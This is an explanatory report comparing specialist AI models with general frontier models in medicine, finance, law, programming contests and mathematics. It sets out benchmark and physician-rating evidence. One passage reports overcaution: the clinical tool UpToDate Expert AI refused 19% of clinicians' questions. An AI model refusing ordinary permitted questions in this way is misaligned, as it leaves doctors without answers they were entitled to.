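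Guru's results on unfamiliar tests are mixed. The researchers trained two final models on the full collection and compared them with other models built on the same Qwen2.5 bases, most of them trained mainly on mathematics. On LiveBench, a general test outside the six fields, the 32-billion-parameter Guru model scored 34.3%, and the best comparison model scored 28.8%. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model scored 18.6%, slightly below a model trained on science and mathematics. Larger models may benefit more from training on many fields, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. On AIME 2024, the larger Guru model scored 34.9%, while one model trained mainly on mathematics scored 47.5%. Their training differed in other ways, so this does not show that training on more fields caused Guru's lower score.

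A leading generalist could do well in many fields without any transfer between them, because its developer may have bought training tasks in every one of those fields, or trained a specialist in each and merged them by distillation. A better test of transfer would leave one field, such as medicine, out of reinforcement learning entirely. Researchers could train copies of a model on one, ten and 100 other kinds of task, giving each copy the same total number of attempts, and see whether the medical score rises with the number of kinds. If it does, a medical specialist would need most of a generalist's training programme to keep up. If it stays flat, the specialist's developer could take an open base model and buy only medical tasks.

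## Medical models compared with the general models they were made from

Many developers have trained an open base model further on medicine, mostly through continued pretraining and fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Comparing these models with their bases is an unusually clean test of specialist training. Each medical model shares its base's size, design and original training data, so if it answers medical questions better, the added training must be the reason.

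Developers of medical models have usually reported improvements over the general models they started from. Independent researchers who repeated the comparisons more carefully found few improvements in English but some in other languages.

### Ten language models and two image models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) expands a 2024 paper by the same team. It compares ten medical language models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with the general models they were made from, which were mostly versions of Meta's Llama. It does the same for two vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Most of the medical models were adapted by training them mainly on PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers.

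Some of the tests covered medical knowledge, as licensing exams do. Others used medical images or clinical notes, for example to determine whether a note shows that the patient has asthma. The researchers tested each model with no worked examples in the prompt and with three. They also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for a test and compared them again.

To be fair to both sides, they chose the prompt separately for each model. In the three-example tests, they usually tried 11 layouts with ten sets of examples, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on a separate set of questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how much of any difference could be luck. A medical model won or lost only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, and otherwise it tied. The table gives the medical models' results as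 a percentage of all pairings of a model with a test:

| Questions | Setting | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge | Both fine-tuned | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
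| Clinical notes | Both fine-tuned | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |
| Medical images | No examples | 6.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Medical images | Three examples | 6.3 | 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Medical images | Both fine-tuned | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

Without fine-tuning, the medical models lost more often than they won on every kind of question. But many of their losses on medical knowledge seem to come from how they answered rather than from a lack of knowledge. When the researchers forced every model to pick one of the answer letters, the loss rate on prompts with no examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and the win rate rose to 16.9%. So the added training left medical knowledge roughly unchanged and made some models worse at giving a usable answer.

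Fine-tuning brought out a real but small benefit. The medical models then never lost on medical knowledge, and their average gain was 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, fine-tuning made the pairs almost indistinguishable. (Two identical models would each win about 2.5% of the time by chance under this test, so win and loss rates of 6.7% and 2.7% mean little.)

The pairs are not perfectly matched, because some developers trained their models on more than medicine. Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B won 87.5% and 75% of the clinical-note tests with no examples, by far the best results of the ten. Both had also been trained on general conversations or questions and answers, while their base, Llama-2-70B, had not been trained to follow instructions. When the base was given three examples of what an answer should look like, Clinical-Camel won none of the clinical-note tests and lost two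 of three. Med42-v1 still won two of three, so medical training may explain more of its advantage than of Clinical-Camel's.

### How prompt choice can create a false gain

Language models are sensitive to prompt details that a person would barely notice. On one set of clinical questions, Clinical-Camel did best when the prompt had asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while its base model, given the same instructions, did best with hash marks and a colon.

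Suppose a medical model and its base model know the same amount of medicine, and each scores 60% with its own best prompt and 55% with the other's. A developer who tunes a prompt for the medical model and tests both models with it will report a 5-point gain from medical training. That gain comes only from the choice of prompt, since testing both with the base model's best prompt would show a 5-point loss.

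Jeong and colleagues measured how the choice of prompt affects comparisons between medical models and the general models they were made from. With three examples in the prompt and a prompt chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel won none of the medical knowledge tests and lost 36.4%. When both it and its general model got the prompt tuned for Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. Skipping the statistical test can be just as misleading. LLaVA-Med, one of the image models, won 12.5% of its comparisons when a win had to be statistically significant and 62.5% when any higher score counted as a win.

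Using both shortcuts raised the medical language models' win rate on medical knowledge, with no examples in the prompt, from 9.0% to 74.2%. None of the papers that introduced these models had reported a statistical test, and some had not compared the model with the general model it was made from. That could explain why so many developers believed their medical training had worked.

### Six tasks with clinical documents

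Exam questions are a poor guide to hospital work, where a model has to read long and untidy documents. Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025), in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, therefore compared 12 biomedical models with general ones on six tasks:

- deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical note, contradicts it or neither
- listing a patient's health problems from a doctor's notes
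- summarising questions that members of the public had asked about their health
- answering questions about long fictional patient records, including questions that the records don't answer
- answering patients' questions about their discharge summaries
- assigning standard diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, from a list of more than 70,000

The paper's headline is that 11 of the 12 models got worse, but this means worse on at least one task. Four models got worse on all six. Averaging over the tasks each model took, eight of the 12 scored below their bases and four above. (The two oldest bases could not read the longer documents, so the models built on them took only three tasks.)

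The losses were largest on long documents. Med42-70B had gained 2.8 points on exam questions, according to its developers, but it lost an average of 15.1 points on the three long-document tasks. Its score for recognising that a record did not contain the answer fell by 79 points. Other biomedical models made up diagnosis codes or repeated the same words over and over.

The comparison for OpenBioLLM-8B may be unfair. It scored 29 points lower on the first task than a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions, but Jeong and colleagues list the plain version of Llama 3 as its base. If they are right, some of the gap reflects instruction training that OpenBioLLM-8B never had.

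The few gains came mostly from models built on the first version of Mistral-7B, the weakest of the base models tested on all six tasks. The best of these, BioMistral-7B-DARE, beat its base on every task. But the second version of Mistral-7B, a general model of the same size, beat BioMistral-7B-DARE on every task, so a hospital would have gained more by waiting for it than by using the medical model.

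### German, French and Swedish

Medical training has done better in languages other than English. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, extracted 5.1 billion words of medical text from a large collection of German web pages. They continued the pretraining of three models on it and then merged each result with its original, which means blending the two sets of parameters into one model. These are the average scores on four German medical tests:

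| Model | Original | After medical training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The training cut the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and the original 24-billion-parameter model from 12.9 points to 6.7. GPT-4.1-mini, another AI model, also judged pairs of written answers. The original Qwen won 9% of comparisons with the original 24-billion-parameter model. The merged medical version won 31%, though the larger general model still won most of the time.

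The medical version of the 24-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher than the original on the tests but lost to it when GPT-4.1-mini judged their answers. The researchers suspect that the merging method may be part of the reason, since they had not tuned its settings for larger models. They also relied on machine-translated questions and an AI judge, which may rate a certain style above correctness.

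French results are weaker. Mannion, Macaire and colleagues (2026), in *Is Biomedical Specialization Still Worth It?*, trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 884 million words of French medical text, mostly scientific papers. Across 56 comparisons on French medical questions, seven gains and one loss were significant by a fairly lenient standard. The gains were mainly in the smaller models. On anatomy, the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.1% to 58.5%, while the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 62.2% to 61.5%. The one significant loss was in the 8-billion-parameter model, on a harder set of health questions.

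A developer can also fine-tune a model on medical questions and answers instead of continuing pretraining on raw text. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Medical LLM Adaptation*, compared these methods in French across three model families. On multiple-choice questions, combining the two methods gave the best score most often, but the advantage over fine-tuning alone was small and often not significant. They recommend fine-tuning as the default because it is cheaper. On open-ended questions, fine-tuning alone often made the writing worse, while continued pretraining brought the wording closer to the reference answers.

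Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini (2026) calculate in *Thesis Proposal* that, for a model with a billion parameters, their planned continued pretraining takes about 600 times as much computing as their instruction tuning.

In an earlier French study, *Adaptation des connaissances médicales pour les grands modèles de langue* (Belmadani, Favre and colleagues, 2025), the gain from training depended heavily on the starting model. Two stages of training raised the plain version of Mistral-7B from 0.9% to 47.8% on translated medical questions. Most of that rise can't be medical knowledge, since guessing would score far more than 0.9%. The same training raised the version that already followed instructions only from 40.0% to 43.2%. BioMistral, which was made by training that version on English medical papers, fell from 41.4% to 34.5%. On questions originally written in French, however, the last two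 models both ended at about 35.5%. Earlier medical training in English therefore did not help prepare the model for French, and may have done harm.

*Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on English and Swedish medical questions raised the score of a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) from 28% to 72% on a Swedish version of a medical exam. The training included questions from the same exam collection, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of test.

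### Why added training helps some models and not others

Most of these results fit the explanation that medical training helps when it contains material the base model has not already learned. Developers of general models collect public text on a huge scale, and Jeong and colleagues point out that open pretraining collections often include PubMed. Training a large model on PubMed again teaches it little. A general model has usually seen much less medical text in German or Swedish than in English, and a small model retains less of what it has seen.

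The effects of language, model size and the age of the base model are hard to separate, though. Doll's weaker models were also the smaller ones, and Mannion used newer base models than Doll but trained them on much less medical text. Further pretraining on unfamiliar text can also do harm if that text is too unlike the original data, according to a 2024 study that Doll and colleagues cite.

By the same reasoning, private records should be the most useful training material, because no general developer has them. Researchers are starting to use them. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) describes training on reports from a Finnish biobank, and Ferrazzi and colleagues have 125 million words of notes from an Italian emergency department. But the medical models in Jeong's comparison learned mostly from public papers, which are written very differently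 from a doctor's notes. Their poor results on clinical notes are therefore weak evidence of what a hospital could achieve with its own archive.

### Forgetting

Medical training weakened some of these models in other subjects and languages. Mannion's 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 35.6% to 26.2% on business questions in French, and the smallest model fell from 19.5% to 8.8% on computer science. In the Swedish study, training on English medical questions alone cut the score on the Swedish exam from 28% to 11% while raising the English score from 41% to 67%.

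Dada and colleagues saw declines in abilities that included following instructions, keeping track of a long record and indicating when information is missing. A hospital needs its model to have these abilities, though it may not care whether the model has lost knowledge of business studies. Medical work depends on skills that general training supplies, so a specialist that loses them gets worse at medicine too. This is some of the better evidence that a medical model needs breadth, though it concerns general language skills rather than knowledge of law or programming.

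Merging takes little compute and partly remedies the losses. It removed nearly all of the significant losses in Mannion and colleagues' models and kept much of the medical gain in the smaller ones. BioMistral-7B-DARE, the only model that improved on all six of Dada's tasks, was also merged. But Doll's merged Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, as judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 12 for the original.

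### What a tie with the base model means

When a medical model only matches its base model, the extra medical training was probably not worth its cost. The base may have done as well because training on other fields made it good at medicine, or because its pretraining data already included the same medical papers. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to pretrain a model without the medical text, or on the medical text alone, and none of these studies did so.

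A tie also doesn't show that a larger generalist would beat the specialist. That depends on size, budget and age, which a matched pair holds fixed, so finding out requires testing clinical products directly against frontier models. Doll's results offer a hint at small scale, where tripling the model's size helped more than adding 5 billion words of medical text did.

Better medical training may also achieve more. Most of the models that Jeong and Dada tested date from 2023 and 2024, and none had more than 70 billion parameters. Data quality seems to matter. Internist.ai, which Dada and colleagues single out for its high-quality training data, gained 14 points on long patient records but lost 16 on summarising the public's questions. Timing may also matter, since DatologyAI got more from specialist text by mixing it into pretraining from the start. A developer who begins with someone else's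 finished model cannot do this.

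## Specialists against frontier models in finance, medicine and law

Head-to-head tests compare specialist products with the best general models on the market, which is the choice a buyer faces. These systems differ in size, budget, age, search tools and the hidden instructions their developers give them.

### Finance in 2023

BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg announced in March 2023, is the best-known attempt to pretrain a professional specialist model from scratch. It had 50 billion parameters, and almost half of its training collection was general text (345 billion tokens, compared with 363 billion tokens of financial text). In Bloomberg's tests, it outperformed general models of 20 billion to 176 billion parameters on most financial tasks.

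OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on eight sets of financial questions and compared its scores with those of Bloomberg's model and of small models built for one task each. The table gives accuracy for the two calculation tasks and the F1 score for the rest. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. All figures are percentages, and a dash means there was no score to compare.

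| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Best older general model | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 50 | 84 |
| Tone towards a particular subject | 88.1 | 75.1 | 53.1 | 87.1 |
| Tone of tweets about a share | 72.1 | – | – | 72.0 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 82.7 |
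| Finding how named parties are related | 46.9 | – | – | 56.3 |
| Calculations from company reports | 78.0 | – | – | 68.9 |
| The same, over a conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 36.3 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT by between 4 and 35 points on four of the five tasks they shared. The cheaper model behind ChatGPT at the time also beat BloombergGPT on three. The two companies' models were the same age, so age doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues suggest model size as a reason. OpenAI had also trained its models on human feedback, which they think helps with answering questions but not with labelling. Some of the test sets had been public for years, so GPT-4 may have seen part of them in training.

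The small models did best at applying a fixed set of labels. The one that found names in agreements was an older statistical method, not a language model. It scored 82.7% after training on similar agreements and 17.2% after training on general text, so it had learned to label one kind of document. A bank can use a model like that to sort millions of headlines into the same six categories, but not for anything else. On the calculations, which take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4 beat the single-task models by 9 and 15 points.

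BloombergGPT did beat general models up to three times its size on most of these tasks. Training on financial text evidently helped, but not enough to make up for whatever OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

The medical comparison mentioned in earlier sections first appeared as a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). It tested two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the general models scored higher. Both clinical products use retrieval, which means they search a library of medical sources and write an answer from what they find. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 used newer general models and added a rating by physicians.

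It had three stages. The first used 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physicians' marking criteria, and a panel of three AI models graded the answers. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at the hospital system NYU Langone had put to its in-house version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores for the first two stages, and the *Peer Review File* published by the journal gives the physicians' ratings.

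| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Physicians' rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude led OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be luck. The physicians' ratings are more persuasive. Three physicians rated each answer on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, for a total of 1,800 ratings. Each of the 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools on average. The clinical tools did no better than the AI summary above Google's search results. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

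Individual ratings were noisy. The physicians' agreement scored 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers point out that 89% to 95% of ratings fell within one point of each other, but that is not hard on a four-point scale when most answers get a 3 or a 4. Still, each system's average is based on 300 ratings, so the gap between the two groups is probably real.

UpToDate's low rating may be mostly due to its refusals, which are a real fault in a product but weak evidence about its medical knowledge. It refused to answer 19% of the questions, against 1% to 3% for the general models. If the physicians gave each refusal the lowest mark on every scale, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.68, level with the best general models. If they gave refusals a 2, the average was 3.44. Excluding refusals, UpToDate's low-scoring answers drew 20 written complaints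 from the physicians, about the same as GPT-5.2's (21) and Claude's (19).

OpenEvidence drew 52 complaints, including 13 of the 18 about disorganised answers. Its clarity score was 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness "was communication, not knowledge". That seems a little generous, since 27 of the 52 complaints were about missing content, and in 12 of those the missing content mattered for safety. These counts are rough because the complaints were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

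### What the reviewers objected to

One of the journal's two reviewers thought the first version had fundamental flaws. OpenAI had made HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and an OpenAI model came first. The researchers replaced the grader with the panel of three models from different companies and added the physicians' ratings. The reviewer still saw some circularity in testing and grading with models from the same companies, and asked that the physicians' ratings count as the main evidence. The researchers agreed and wrote this into the paper.

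The same reviewer objected that both public tests might have been in the general models' training data. The researchers argued that contamination was an unlikely explanation because they got the same result on the hospital's questions, which had never been public. They also dropped their statistical comparison of "clinical" and "general" systems as groups, since there were only two clinical systems and three general ones. They withdrew a claim that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become artificial, and limited their conclusion about specialisation to "particular tasks".

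Two objections remained after the revisions. The researchers typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but reached the general models through programming interfaces (APIs), which avoid the hidden limits of a website. They replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. The reviewer also suggested at least matching the length and format of answers, but they declined because a doctor using the product has to accept its format. That is the right choice for a buyer, but not for anyone trying to compare medical ability.

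The other problem is that the systems tested on the two public tests dated from different months. The researchers first queried the clinical tools between September and November 2025 and tested the general models in February 2026. All the systems dated from the same month only for the hospital's questions. The second reviewer said that general models currently improve faster because so much money goes into them, and that tuning for one field may matter more if their progress slows. The researchers accepted this and called their results a snapshot.

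After publication, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology, according to Spichak. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system for a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. The researchers replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required and stood by the results. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the results because the full set of hospital questions was not released. These objections do not change the ratings. Ghassemi, the MIT researcher, raised the more useful doubt that general models write fluently, so a rating that includes clarity will favour them.

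### Two studies in which clinical tools won

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result within weeks. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. In a blind test, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all accessed through APIs, and the general models could search the web.

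Each system's score is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and, by the widest margin, the quality of its sources. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83% of the time, which may partly explain its poor results. Answer length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because physicians favoured OpenEvidence even when its answer was shorter.

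OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. However, none of the researchers works for the company, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed, 1.2% completed the survey, and about half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 points among account holders. Familiarity with OpenEvidence therefore probably explains some of the preference, but not all of it.

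The other study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), has no such sponsor. It tests AI systems on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take across these cases, and three physicians rated how much good or harm each would do. The AI system writes a plan for each case, and a grading program checks which of the listed actions it recommended.

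The main score is an F1 score that gives mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Suppose a case has one action that would be severely harmful to omit, one moderately harmful and two mildly harmful, for a total weight of 34. A system that omits only the moderate one and adds one mildly harmful suggestion scores 2 × 26 / (34 + 27) = 85%. If it omits only the severe one and adds the same suggestion, it scores 2 × 10 / (34 + 11) = 44%. The score therefore mainly rewards complete plans, and more than 80% of the severe errors the researchers recorded were omissions.

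In the study's first version, from December 2025, one clinical product led the best general model by what a *Nature Medicine* reviewer called "a very narrow margin". In the current version, the lead is wider and doesn't depend on one product. Wu and colleagues tested four clinical retrieval tools and 20 recent language models. The four tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe harm, and as a group they outscored the four best general models. Across all the systems, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. (Doing nothing would have been potentially severe in 37%.)

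Any bias in the design probably favoured the general models, because general models drafted the list of possible actions, Google's Gemini did the grading, and some of the researchers consult for Google.

### Why the results conflict

Both physician surveys took their questions from users of a product that then did well. The general models won on questions that NYU's clinicians had asked a version of GPT, and OpenEvidence won on those that Feng's clinicians had asked OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask general models and OpenEvidence different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician who helped lead the NOHARM study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases.

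But the choice of questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both teams also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence came well behind all three general models on it in the *Nature Medicine* study, and ahead of all three in Feng and colleagues' test, by 14.1 points on accuracy. AI models graded the answers against fixed criteria in the first study, while physicians chose between two answers in the second. The teams also tested different versions of OpenEvidence. The *Nature Medicine* researchers had first tested a version from the previous autumn through a website, while Feng's team used the June 2026 version through an API.

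That last difference may matter a good deal. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both ways, and each scored lower when people typed in the cases by hand. The two rounds were some weeks apart, so product updates could explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that the *Nature Medicine* study understated what the clinical tools could do, though not necessarily what a doctor using them in a browser would have got.

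The general models scored higher when Wu and colleagues instructed them to give complete answers. The same instruction lowered the clinical tools' scores, probably because their developers had already written careful instructions. As a group, the general models still scored lower than the clinical tools, but a hospital with a competent technical team could get part of what a clinical product offers by writing better prompts. It could get more by having several general models check each other's answers, which also raised scores if the final reviewer was a strong model.

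NOHARM deserves the most weight of the three because it covers the most products and no vendor ran it. But it measures only some of what matters, and a clinical tool can give more complete answers yet be less useful to doctors who want a clear answer in 30 seconds. The evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that a good clinical product was at least competitive with the best general models on the questions doctors ask at work, and the *Nature Medicine* result is not a safe basis for assuming otherwise.

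According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, OpenEvidence has since tested a new model, Darwin, against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Darwin came first on four medical tests, including NOHARM. On MedQA it answered all 660 questions correctly, while the others missed between two and six, so the scores are too close to perfect to rank the models. The other results would be more convincing if they came from an independent tester, and only research and institutional partners can use Darwin so far.

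### Why these tests say little about specialist training

None of the three studies compares specialist training with general training, because outsiders don't know how most of these products were built. TechTarget notes that the clinical tools' base models and training methods are not public. Doximity, which makes a rival product called DoxGPT, had physicians compare its answers with those of other tools. In 67% of 1,315 comparisons, the physicians rated their preferred answer as nearly the same as the other or only slightly better. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) calls this unsurprising, given that the tools rely on "comparable foundational language models". Doximity competes with the makers of these tools, but it is in a position to know how such products are made.

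Suppose a clinical tool is a rented general model with a medical library and instructions added. Comparing it with the plain general model can't show whether training in law or programming makes a model better at medicine, because both have had that training. If the tool does better, the library and instructions are worth having, and if it does worse, they are badly done or the rented model is out of date.

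Web search alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between the products, since the general models had it in both physician surveys. A better-chosen library might explain it, or knowledge of how doctors like their answers. Feng and colleagues credit "substantial engineering and customization", which covers both explanations and could also include extra training.

Models whose origins are known give better evidence about training. Google made MedGemma, for example, by further training its open-weight Gemma 3 on medicine. MedGemma would count as one more clinical system in a *Nature*-style comparison of products, but its base model is public.

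*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares MedGemma with general models of several sizes. Larger and more expensive models often did better, but MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. According to the paper, MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version has 1/500 the computing cost of the most expensive rival. A clinic that needs to read images cheaply on its own machines has a good reason to choose it, even if a frontier model would do better on a hard case.

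On questions about treating HIV, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma often ranked second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in generation, size and overall ability. The same caution applies to every comparison in this section.

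### Law

The clearest case in law is Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. In 2024, Harvey and OpenAI built a custom model by further training one of OpenAI's general models on about 10 billion tokens of American case law. OpenAI reported that lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Both companies stood to benefit from a high number, but such a wide margin is hard to attribute to the choice of prompt.

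The advantage of being specialised didn't last long. In May 2025, Harvey reported that seven general models now beat its original system on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test of legal work, less than a year after it first scored that system. Harvey has no obvious motive to exaggerate this. The original system included more than the case-law model, so the two results aren't quite comparable, and the general models that overtook it were newer. They may have improved at law because better reasoning carries over from mathematics and programming, or because their developers had started paying lawyers to write training tasks.

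## Specialists against frontier models in mathematics, programming contests and natural science

It is easier to tell whether a specialist or a generalist model did better in mathematics, programming contests and natural science than in medicine or law, where professionals often disagree about which of two answers is better. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, contest organisers run each program on fixed tests, and experiments can show whether a designed protein binds to its target. It can still be unclear why one model did better.

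### Programming contests

In 2024, OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the team built it from o1, a general reasoning model, by adding more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and a hand-designed strategy for choosing which answers to submit. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Following the strategy, it ran them on made-up test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, scored the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

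o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, without the strategy. The researchers took about 1,000 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, and a gold medal required about 360.

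o3 had learned to do some of what the engineers had designed for o1-ioi. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. Ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, show how much each step added:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1 with extra coding training | 1807 | 93 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
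| The same, with the full hand-designed strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 without a hand-designed strategy | 2724 | 99.8 |

The extra coding training added 134 points and the hand-designed selection added 407. o3 then beat the system with both additions by 510. This is good evidence for Sutton's claim about methods, since learning with more computation replaced engineers' knowledge of how to win contests. But it does little to show that breadth makes a model better at programming, because o3 was newer and had much more training, some of it on programming. To test breadth, OpenAI would have had to train a second o3 with all of its reinforcement learning on programming and see whether it did worse.

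Hand-designed strategies can still help a weaker model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes an Nvidia method that groups and ranks large numbers of programs, much as o1-ioi did. With this method, the open-weight general model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI. A developer without a frontier model can therefore make up part of the difference by using more compute on each answer.

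### Mathematics in 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind built specialists for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and was trained by reinforcement learning on the proofs that passed. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces geometrical facts by fixed rules. After people translated the problems into formal language, the two systems solved four of the six and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

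A year later, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI presented its model as a general reasoner. Gemini is a general model, but DeepMind gave this version some specialist preparation, with extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems.

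Prose's advantage is probably that people have written far more mathematics in it than in Lean. AlphaProof got exact feedback on every attempt but had few formal problems to practise on, so this specialist depended on a generalist for its training material. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate ordinary problems into Lean. A model that reasons in prose can learn directly from textbooks and papers, but nobody can check its work automatically until someone formalises it.

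### The 2026 proofs

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI said it was a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) reported further results on ten long-standing problems.

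On October 6, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems across most broad areas of mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI's model attempted. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the results came from an "internal frontier model" that it hopes to release, and took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. A specialist would struggle to compete at that price.

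The proof of the local smoothing conjecture came less than two weeks later. The conjecture, from 1991, says that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. It implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, and that the key step was constructing a new differential equation. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with results in computer science and physics. That range suggests a general model, but it is less clear than in the May case how much special preparation the system had.

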